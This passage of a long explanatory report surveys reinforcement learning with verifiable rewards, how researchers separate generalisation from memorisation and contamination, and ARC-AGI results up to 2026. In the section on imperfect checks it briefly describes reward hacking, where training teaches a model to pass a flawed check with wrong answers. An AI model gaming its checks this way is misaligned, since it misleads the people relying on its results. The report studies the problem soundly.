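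Whether any of this counts as new ability depends partly on how one defines it. Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies in Qwen's solutions before and after training. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions followed a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model would never use such a strategy, and in their theory, coverage widens because training changes how often the model picks strategies it already has. In favor of new ability, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end.

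*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) distinguishes between discovering new solutions, sharpening reliable ones and preserving rare ones. Ordinary RLVR mostly sharpens. The Manufactoria experiment shows that RLVR can also discover new solutions when developers design the rewards for that purpose. All these experiments used fairly small open models, with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are better evidence of how the method works than of how much it can achieve in the largest systems.

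### Why checking is often easier than solving

The loop works because checking a solution can take much less computation than finding one. Suppose the task is to choose, from a list of 60 numbers, some that add up to exactly one million. There are about 10^18 possible selections, but checking any one of them takes at most 59 additions. A model that finds a correct selection in only 1% of its attempts can therefore collect correct ones to train on, because the check discards the other 99%. This training data is better than the model's average work and can be better than anyone else's.

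Checking can also be as hard as solving. The rules of chess settle who won a game, but confirming that a particular move was the best one can take as much analysis as finding it. Checking that something doesn't exist is also hard. One failed input proves that a program has a bug, but a program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a test suite covers a tiny fraction of them. Yang and colleagues point out that when tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty, human evaluators may need a model's help to find errors.

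An imperfect check is most dangerous on hard problems. If 1% of attempts are correct and another 2% are wrong but pass the check, two thirds of the rewarded attempts are wrong, and practice will make the model better at passing the check with wrong answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. If half the attempts were correct and 2% were wrong but passed, only about 4% of the rewarded attempts would be wrong.

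### Which tasks have a check

The quality of the check varies widely between kinds of work.

| Task | What can score an attempt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Board games | The rules | None, if the rules are exact |
| Formal proofs | A proof checker | The formal statement may differ from the intended one |
| Mathematics with known answers | Comparison with the answer | Wrong reasoning can reach the right answer |
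| Programming | A test suite | Code can pass the tests and fail elsewhere |
| Essays and advice | A model trained on people's preferences | It may favour what merely looks good |
| Laboratory work | The experiment's result | Each result may take months |
| Long projects | The eventual outcome | Few results, and luck affects them |
| Research taste | Whether a chosen question proves fruitful | Nobody sees what the rejected questions would have yielded |

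The speed of a check matters as much as its accuracy. At a 1% success rate, the first success takes 100 attempts on average. Checking that many takes under two minutes with a test suite that runs in a second, but 25 years if each attempt is a three-month experiment and the laboratory runs one at a time. Running experiments in parallel or simulating them helps, but a simulation has to be accurate about whatever the experiment was meant to find out.

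Yang and colleagues survey substitutes for an exact check, including models that grade answers against a list of criteria and rewards for answers that agree with the model's other attempts. These substitutes allow practice on many more tasks, but their scores only approximate what people want, and rewarding agreement will reinforce a mistake that the model makes most of the time. Even an exact check can leave out something that matters. For example, a proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but not whether it was worth proving.

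### Whether the gains carry over to other work

Practice on checkable tasks could still improve work that is hard to check, if the skills carry over. Some sceptics expect gains only in the fields that developers train on. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this by training copies of Qwen3-4B on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the types of prompt and reward.

Practice on competition mathematics raised the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training set contained almost no programming. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended conversation judged by another model, also rose, from 4.3% to 29.9%. A copy trained on conversations, with a reward model that predicts people's preferences, reached 61.2%. The gain from mathematics was thus 45% of the gain from direct training. On Arena-Hard, a second conversation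 test judged by a model, the share was 71%.

The conversation-trained copy also scored 79.2% on MATH500, against 79.8% for the copy trained on mathematics and 71.6% for the base model. This suggests that much of the gain came from a general improvement in how the model used what it had already learned. Better formatting explains little of the gain, since mathematics training reduced reasoning errors on MATH500 by 7 percentage points and formatting errors by 1.2.

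Other experiments found less transfer, or none. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems, and on many tasks outside mathematics one improved while the other got worse. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, the model could solve 84 of 100 mathematics problems both before and after it learned to search, gaining three and losing three. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics damaged other skills less than imitation did, but brought only limited gains outside mathematics.

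Training on puzzles had a more encouraging result. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on worked puzzle solutions and then had it practice on puzzles, with no mathematics at either stage. Its ceiling on a set of very hard mathematics problems rose from 16% to 36%. Part of the gain came from the worked solutions, and part from a change that stopped practice from suppressing habits such as proposing a hypothesis and backtracking when it fails.

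The evidence therefore shows that gains can extend beyond the trained field, but not that they reliably do. Most of these tests also measure transfer to other tasks with short, checkable answers. A better score at programming or chat is weak evidence of better judgement about which research question to pursue.

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. In its experiments on artificial tasks, a general preference for working out a problem's structure carried over to mathematics, while accurate execution still needed practice in the field itself. If that holds more widely, a model could learn from mathematics to break a biology problem into parts but still need results from slow experiments to become good at designing them.

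## How researchers tell practised skill from generalisation

When a model improves at a task it doesn't seem to have practised, it may have learned something general, or its training data may have held more examples of the task than anyone realised. To find out which, researchers look for problems that practised skill alone can't solve, so they have to decide what makes a problem new.

### Four ways a problem can be new

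Arithmetic provides simple examples.

- An unseen instance of a known type. Few texts contain the sum 48,173 + 29,564, but anyone who can add can do it.
- A new combination of known parts. A pupil who can add, and can convert pounds to dollars, gets a bill with prices in both currencies for the first time.
- A new rule to infer. Given 3 # 5 = 11 and 2 # 4 = 8, the solver has to work out what # means before tackling 6 # 1. (Doubling the first number and adding the second fits both examples, and gives 13.) The ARC-AGI puzzles, which Chollet designed, are of this kind.
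- A problem that needs a new concept. Someone who knows only the numbers from zero upwards can't say what to add to 5 to get 3 without inventing negative numbers.

There is no sharp line between these kinds, and which one a problem belongs to depends on the solver. Someone who has done a thousand puzzles like the one with # may see it as another instance of a known type.

Chollet instead classifies systems by the range of situations they can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses from a list of every possible position doesn't generalise at all, because it never meets a position that isn't on the list. Local generalisation, or robustness, means handling new cases of a known task after training on many similar ones, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs labels a new one. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, means handling a whole category of related tasks,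 including situations the system's makers couldn't foresee. His example is a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation means handling new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he thought that only humans, and possibly some other species, could do this.

Solving an unseen sum requires only local generalisation, while inventing negative numbers is much closer to extreme generalisation. Combining parts and inferring rules can fall anywhere between the two, depending on what the system has practised. Chollet counts playing a newly generated level of a familiar video game as local generalisation, because the level comes from a known distribution. By the same reasoning, a model that has trained on thousands of small rule-finding puzzles generalises only locally when it solves another.

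Chollet also distinguishes problems that are new to the system from problems that are new to both the system and its developers. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its developer, Evans, knew what such puzzles looked like and had built in a method for solving them, so in Chollet's view Evans had solved the test, rather than the program.

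### Why "interpolation" explains little

Sceptics often say that neural networks only interpolate, meaning they fill the gaps between training examples and fail outside them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the usual exact definition. Each example is a point whose coordinates are its measurements, such as the brightness of each pixel. The convex hull of the training set consists of every weighted average of those points. Predicting for points inside the hull is interpolation, and predicting for points outside it is extrapolation.

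With a single measurement, a new example is inside the hull if it lies between the smallest and largest training values. A new example with many measurements is almost never inside the hull. Suppose 99 training examples have 100 unrelated measurements each. A new example has a 98% chance of falling within the training range on any one measurement, but only a 13% chance of doing so on all 100, and even then it may lie outside the hull.

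*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point will probably be inside the convex hull of the training points only if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d of them. That is about 11 trillion training points for 100 dimensions and about 6 × 10^27 for 200.

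The same pattern appeared in real images. A trained network turned each photograph in ImageNet, a large image collection, into 512 numbers, and the researchers compared test photographs with training photographs using a random selection of those numbers. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test photographs were inside the hull of the training photographs. With 20 numbers, 26% were inside, and with 30, only 1% were.

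Image classifiers that work well almost always extrapolate, in the sense that the images they classify lie outside the convex hull of their training data, so it is false in this sense that networks only interpolate. But even a trivial change can put an image outside the hull. A photograph of a cat is outside it if one pixel is brighter than that pixel ever was in training, though classifying the photograph is not a new kind of problem. *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes the extent of extrapolation in image classification as "significant yet limited". The hull treats all pixels alike, whereas the novelty of a problem depends on the features that matter for the task. Researchers therefore change those features deliberately and measure the effect on performance.

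### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Base 9 has no digit for nine, so a column that adds up to nine becomes 0 and carries 1. In base 10, 27 + 62 makes 89, but in base 9 it makes 100. The method is the same in both, so a model that has learned how to add, and not just facts about base 10, should be able to add in either base.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered 11 tasks in this way. The table gives some of their results for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, when they asked it to think step by step.

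| Task | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 98.2% in base 10 | 38.6% in base 9 |
| Working out what a Python program outputs | 73.5% | 24.8% when lists count from 1 instead of 0 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | 87.8% | 53.6% with knights and bishops swapped |
| Deducing a conclusion from premises | 98.8% | 82.7% when the premises defy common sense |
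| Completing a set in the card game SET | 100% | 61% with one rule inverted |

Guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 had almost no ability to judge openings from the altered starting position. To check that GPT-4 understood the changed conditions, Wu and colleagues also asked it easier questions, such as which number follows another in base 9. It got 90% of those right, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of the drop in performance.

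With 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base-9 arithmetic rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. Models that did better on the usual tasks also tended to do better on the altered ones, and Wu and colleagues concluded that models both reason and recite.

They see another sign of memorisation in longer sums. Going from two digits to four, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10, and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a higher error rate per digit is enough to explain the steeper fall. If errors are independent, a solver who gets 38.6% of two-digit sums right gets each digit right about 62% of the time, and should therefore get about 15% of four-digit sums right.

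Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models trained this way on questions with rules that contradicted what they knew. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and a 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 64.2% to 36%. The models tended to recite the familiar fact and ignore the rule in the question. Both models are small, so these results are weak evidence about the largest systems of 2026.

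### School problems with new names and numbers

A gentler test keeps the rules and changes the details. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school word problems, and turned them into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test, then tried these on 25 models. For 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the distribution of that model's scores on the new versions.

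Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that a model's score varied across the 50 versions of the test, which they took as a sign of fragile reasoning. Google's Gemma2-9B, for example, scored more than 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst. But luck alone could produce a gap that large. If a model had an 80% chance of getting each question right, whatever the names and numbers, its best and worst scores across 50 versions would differ by about 18 points. The spread does show that the model is unreliable, but an average score of 80% already shows that.

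In one test, researchers added a clause to maths problems that sounded relevant but made no difference to the answer. For example, a problem about how many loaves a baker sold might mention that four of them were sliced. The models' accuracy fell by up to 65%. The researchers suggested that models match problems to patterns in their training data instead of reasoning formally.

In May 2026, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez retested 20 of the same models on the changed names and numbers in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. Using a statistical method that accounts for some templates being harder than others, they found a significant change in accuracy for only eight models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after accounting for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. For one model, Microsoft's phi-2, the drop disappeared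 when it could write a program to do the arithmetic, so its mistakes seem to have been in the arithmetic rather than in choosing what to calculate.

The retest could have missed a drop of a few points in the other 12 models, because a drop that small is hard to detect with only 100 original questions. It still undermines the original paper's broad conclusion. When most models do worse on the same new questions, the questions may be harder. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant clauses, which had caused the largest drops.

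Their models all had under 30 billion parameters and were already old. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 stronger models, some at two levels of reasoning effort. GPT-5 with medium effort scored 1.28 points lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and the average drop was 2.36 points. On GSM-Plus, which mixes irrelevant sentences with other changes, GPT-5's score fell by 3.83 points. So simple changes to school problems no longer make strong models fail on a large scale.

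Singh and colleagues then rewrote the stories more thoroughly while keeping the calculation and answer the same. For example, a problem about a spreading plague became one about a rumour. GPT-5 lost 2.59 points on rewritten GSM8K problems and 9.09 on rewritten GSM-Plus problems, where GPT-5.1 lost 18.4. These drops are partly due to how the problems were chosen, because the researchers discarded many rewrites that three other models had all answered correctly. This left a harder set, and they did not filter the originals in the same way.

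Some of the rewrites may also be faulty. In one example, which uses a type of wording that is often harder for models, Priya spent $1,100 on fruit baskets at 25 cents each and vegetable baskets at a dollar each, and had 1% of her money left as change. She bought four fruit baskets. In a more direct version, the shopper arrives with $1,100 and leaves with $11, so he buys 1,088 of the dollar items. But if Priya spent $1,100, she bought 1,099 vegetable baskets, and a model that gives that answer is correct. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) recommends giving people the problems that a model gets wrong by every method, to find out whether the model or the wording is at fault.

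### Common cases and rare ones

Researchers can also keep the task the same and compare how well a model does on cases that are common in its training data with how well it does on rare ones. If the model is applying a rule, it should do about equally well on both.

Number bases allow a useful comparison because programmers use bases 8 and 16 far more than 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. When Wu and colleagues did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 82.3% of sums right in base 8 and 63% in base 16, but only 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11. When asked to think step by step, Google's PaLM-2 scored 95% on a map-reading task with north and south swapped, compared with 84% on the normal version. This may be because some plotting software measures downwards from the top of the picture.

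In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding rule is the same whatever the message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the result was a likely English sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. The same group later found that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was much better overall but still did better on likely messages.

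People would probably show some of this effect too. Someone who has decoded "the cat sat on the m_t" can guess the missing letter, but couldn't if the words were random. Relying on likely words is sensible when a message is damaged, but it is a fault when the model replaces a correctly decoded word with a likelier one.

Udandarao and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in models that link images with text. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, they counted how often some 4,000 concepts appeared in five training sets and compared the counts with the accuracy of 34 models. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time a concept became ten times as common. If going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds ten points, the next ten points require 9,000 more examples, which are hard to find for a rare concept.

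Rare things can also be harder for other reasons, such as when a rare bird looks very like a common one. Udandarao and colleagues partly addressed this with artificial data and still found the same trend. There is good evidence that these models need many examples of each concept, but it is less clear how far this applies to a reasoning model that can look up a description of the bird before answering.

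### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model might also handle every case it meets without having learned the rule behind them. Gravity is a good test because the rule is known. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The same formula covers planets, moons and falling apples.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It became very good at predicting where a planet would go next. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for formulas that fit its answers. If the network had relied on Newton's law, the search should have recovered something like it. Instead, the formulas made no physical sense and differed between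 groups of solar systems.

This is direct evidence that a network can predict accurately without learning the underlying law. Similarly, Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes and timing of their orbits decades before Newton explained those orbits with a force.

But the experiment may also have tested for something the network had no reason to learn. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so learning how force depends on that mass would hardly have improved the network's predictions. A stronger test would include situations where Newton's law holds but Kepler's shortcuts fail, such as two heavy planets passing close to each other. If a network trained on ordinary orbits predicted those encounters correctly, that would be good evidence that it had learned more than the shapes of orbits.

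### Puzzles that grow

Some puzzles can be solved by the same method at any size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 32,767 for fifteen. Someone who understands the method can in principle solve any size, so a model that solves small puzzles but fails on large ones may have learned the small cases without learning the method.

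In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles at increasing sizes. Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point the models wrote less reasoning, although they hadn't reached their output limit. Giving them the solution method hardly helped. Many readers took these results as proof that the models weren't really reasoning.

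Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), made two main objections. First, the largest puzzles needed longer answers than the models could write. At five tokens per move, a full Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks takes about 164,000 tokens, against a limit of 64,000. Second, some puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, a boat that holds three can't get six or more pairs across under the rules, yet the models scored zero for failing to do it. Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi. This shows they didn't need to list every move, but it is weak evidence of reasoning, because programming courses have used this exact exercise for decades.

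Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests with these objections in mind in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only solvable river crossings, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. But the models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even though the full solution fits well within the output limit.

Small slips could explain even that. A model that gets 99% of its moves right, with no chance to correct the others, would solve a five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, an eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time and a ten-disk puzzle almost never, even if it had learned the method equally well for all three. To distinguish slips from a failure to learn the method, researchers need to report how often each move is right and whether that changes with the size of the puzzle.

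*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tests whether models notice a problem's structure. Each problem is a list of logical conditions. The researchers took 50 conditions and added a second copy with the names changed, so a solver who noticed the repetition could reuse the same work. These problems were about as hard for the models as ones with 100 different conditions, and the models' written reasoning seldom mentioned the pattern. Shuffling the conditions also lowered accuracy in most cases, though their order makes no logical difference. An output limit can't explain why the models missed the shortcut, because using it would have saved them work. But it would help to know how many people notice the repetition in a list of 100 conditions.

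### Contamination and near copies

A model can pass any of these tests if it has already seen the answers. When test questions or answers get into the training data, researchers call it contamination. This often happens by accident, because people discuss popular tests online and developers collect what they write for training. A high score then measures memory, and may fall sharply when someone changes the questions.

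When Singh and colleagues rewrote test questions, some faulty rewrites changed the numbers, so the original answer was no longer correct. Models gave it anyway, which suggests they had memorised it. The researchers also rewrote questions from three tests outside school mathematics. Accuracy fell by about 5% on one from 2022, hardly at all on one from mid-2024, and not at all on one from November 2025. Contamination would produce this pattern, because older tests have had more time to leak into training data. But the tests also cover different subjects, which could explain the difference.

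Removing exact copies of test questions from the training data is not enough, because paraphrases, translations, worked solutions and versions with different numbers remain. A question template with three blanks and 20 possible numbers for each has 8,000 versions. A developer who trains a model on 7,000 of them can truthfully say that it has never seen the other 1,000, but a high score on those shows only local generalisation.

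Formatting can also make a capable model look incapable. When Długosz and colleagues changed the layout of the worked examples in their prompts, Meta's Llama 3 8B left many answers empty. It had solved similar problems in the original layout, so the empty answers don't show that it couldn't do the mathematics.

The most common omission is a human baseline on the altered task. Wu and colleagues suggest that people could adapt to their altered tasks given enough time, but did not test this. Most adults have never added in base 9 and would make mistakes at first. If they did as badly as GPT-4, the results would show a weakness that models share with people and give no reason to expect AI to stop at human level.

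### What a fair test of novelty must control for

Researchers who want to repeat the addition test on a model from 2026 can't reuse base 9, because Wu and colleagues published their questions in 2023 and the model may have trained on them. They could instead invent a kind of addition in which every carried 1 moves two columns to the left rather than one, so that 27 + 45 makes 162. They should keep the rule secret until the model has finished training, and change it before testing the next model, because anything they send to a company's servers is no longer secret.

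They also need to make the two versions differ only in novelty. The ordinary and altered sums should have the same number of digits and carries. A program should check that each question has exactly one answer, and a few people should check that the instructions make sense. The model needs enough room to write out its working, and the scoring should accept a correct answer in any layout. A few very easy questions would show whether the model has understood the rule. The researchers would need about 430 questions of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%.

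People should then take the same test, with the same instructions and plenty of time. Suppose they score 95% on ordinary sums and 85% on altered ones, while the model scores 98% and 80%. The model's score drops by 18 points and people's by 10, so the change lowers the model's score by 8 points more. The model's score on the altered sums also matters, since a model could lose more points than people do and still outscore them.

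This design works for a rule that the researchers state and, with small changes, for one that the model has to infer. It works much less well for problems that need a new concept, because whoever writes the test must already know the concept to mark the answers, and has usually learned it from something the model could also have read. Researchers can try to avoid this by training a model only on texts from before a discovery, but they then have to remove every later text that hints at it. The other option is to use problems that nobody has solved yet.

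## Evidence from puzzles and games built to be unfamiliar

The ARC-AGI puzzles are the best-known tests of whether AI can work out unfamiliar rules. Chollet introduced them in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation now maintains them. The foundation keeps most of the test material secret and gives it to people as well as models, so the tests meet two of the main requirements for a fair comparison. They also bear on the second premise of the ceiling argument, because a model that learns only what its data contains should fail on puzzles whose rules appear nowhere in that data.

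### From coloured grids to games without instructions

A puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of grids, each with up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to find that rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow and leave open shapes alone. Solving the puzzle takes only Core Knowledge. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, people need about 30 seconds for an average puzzle in version 1 and about 300 seconds for one in version 2. In version 2, released in March 2025, the solver may have to apply several rules in sequence.

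Version 3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. A model gets a short prompt saying that it is playing a game and should win. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things or conventions such as green for "go". Random moves sometimes win the first level, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned so far.

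Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are for testing companies' models, and 55 are for a yearly competition. The foundation keeps the last two sets private to avoid contamination, though the set for testing companies' models has a small risk of leaking because it passes through the companies' servers. The private games are also harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, to limit how much practice on the public games can help. To check that the games were novel, the designers asked whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. If so, the games were probably too alike.

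### How version 3 turns actions into a score

The score for each level depends on how many actions the AI took compared with people:

level score = (people's actions ÷ AI's actions)²

The figure for people is the median among those who completed the level. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking does not count. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. Suppose an AI plays such a game as follows.

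| Level | Weight | People's actions | AI's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 64% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | not completed | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | not reached | 0% |

The weighted sum is 1 + 0.5 + 1.92 = 3.42 out of a possible 15, so the AI scores 22.8% for the game. Its final result is the average over all games. An AI that beats people on a level can earn a small bonus, but its score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed, here 6/15, or 40%. (The foundation's text caps a level score at 115%, but its formula applies a cap of 1.15 to the ratio before squaring, which would allow 132%.) The test stops an AI once it has used five times as many actions as people, so the slowest possible success on a level scores 4%.

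An ordinary person would probably score well below 100%. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation could include it if at least two finished. So "humans can solve every game" means that somebody solved each game, not that any one person solved them all. The median number of actions for a level also leaves out people who never completed it. Someone who finished every level with 1.5 times the median number of actions would score 44%. Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%, but the scoring rule gives no reason to expect that.

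Soon after the launch, the foundation also lowered its standard for human performance. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original rule, which compared AI with the second-best of the ten people and gave no bonus. If the second-best person needed 30 actions and the median person 40, an AI that took 40 would score 56% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. The change made almost no difference to the first results, because every model scored close to zero under both rules.

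### The scores from 2020 to 2026

| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | about 0% |
| 1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% |
| 2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| 2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
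| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's settings | 99.9% |

Training language models on far more text between 2019 and 2024 hardly helped with version 1. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, the best competition entry reached 53.5% by training further during the test. OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7% that December. The ARC Prize Foundation attributes the jump to reasoning during the test, and reports that models answering without such reasoning still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026.

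Scores initially fell on version 2. OpenAI's o3 scored 3%, as reported in the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its next model.

Progress on version 3 was faster still. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. GPT-5.6 Sol, released about three months later, scored 7.8% and was the first leading model to complete a game in the foundation's tests. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% the same month. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the foundation published two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%.

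Later results support the same conclusion. In *ARC Prize 2026*, an article on the technology site Paktechstan, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on version 3 with OpenAI's settings. He also reports that four teams passed 85% in the version 2 competition, where the previous year's winner had scored 24%, and that Tufa Labs won the version 3 competition with 72.56%.

### Why one model has two scores

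Astra's two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model can remember from one move to the next and which tools it can use. With the foundation's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its visible replies. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves, and the software condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

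OpenAI had complained about this before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. In one public game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up, but Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results at every level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

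| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest effort setting, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. So most of the points it lost under the Standard harness seem to come from forgetting or writing poor notes, not from failing to work out the rules. More reasoning also usually made the runs cheaper, probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves.

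The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. But the headline overstates the harness's effect. If OpenAI's settings tripled Sol's score on the private games too, Sol would have reached only about 23%, so most of the difference between the two models would remain.

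The Standard harness is better for ranking models, because every company's model plays under the same conditions. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since the human participants kept their memories between moves. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness, and it now publishes both scores.

### How earlier models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 recorded games and reasoning traces from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models usually noticed what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a container to the right angle and then dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint, but it never combined the two into a plan.

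The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to destroy bricks. Training data hurt the model's play here, because a superficial resemblance led it to waste its moves testing Breakout's rules.

Winning a level could also mislead the models. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character, because the level could be won despite this mistake. The second level required pushing shapes into matching outlines, but Opus kept clicking on the outlines to fill them. GPT-5.5 had the opposite weakness. It often mentioned the right idea, then went on considering others and never acted on it.

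These findings are informative but somewhat imprecise. Coding agents reviewed the traces first, and a person then checked the conclusions. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the ordinary test, so its reasoning came from special runs with prompts for fuller explanations.

Later models failed for different reasons. According to the ARC Prize remarks that Alberto quotes, GPT-5.6 Sol almost always figured out how a game worked, but lost when it had to combine many steps into a plan. In one game, it found that it could leave a piece on a side track until the piece was needed. If this account is right, the main obstacle changed within about three months from understanding the rules to planning with them.

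### How Astra plays

Astra turned what it saw into compact notation. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for changing the lengths of two coloured mechanisms. In another, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record the turn, its position, that it was carrying nothing, and the direction it faced. It also kept lists of rules and of the screen coordinates of each control. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but considered Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

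In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. In a maze game, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to fight guards, predict patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. An engineer might approach the game the same way, but the results aren't comparable with those of people, who had no computer to program.

With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that AI would still need more actions than people even after it learned to finish the games. ARC Prize now finds that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

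### Whether Astra learned the games or had prepared for them

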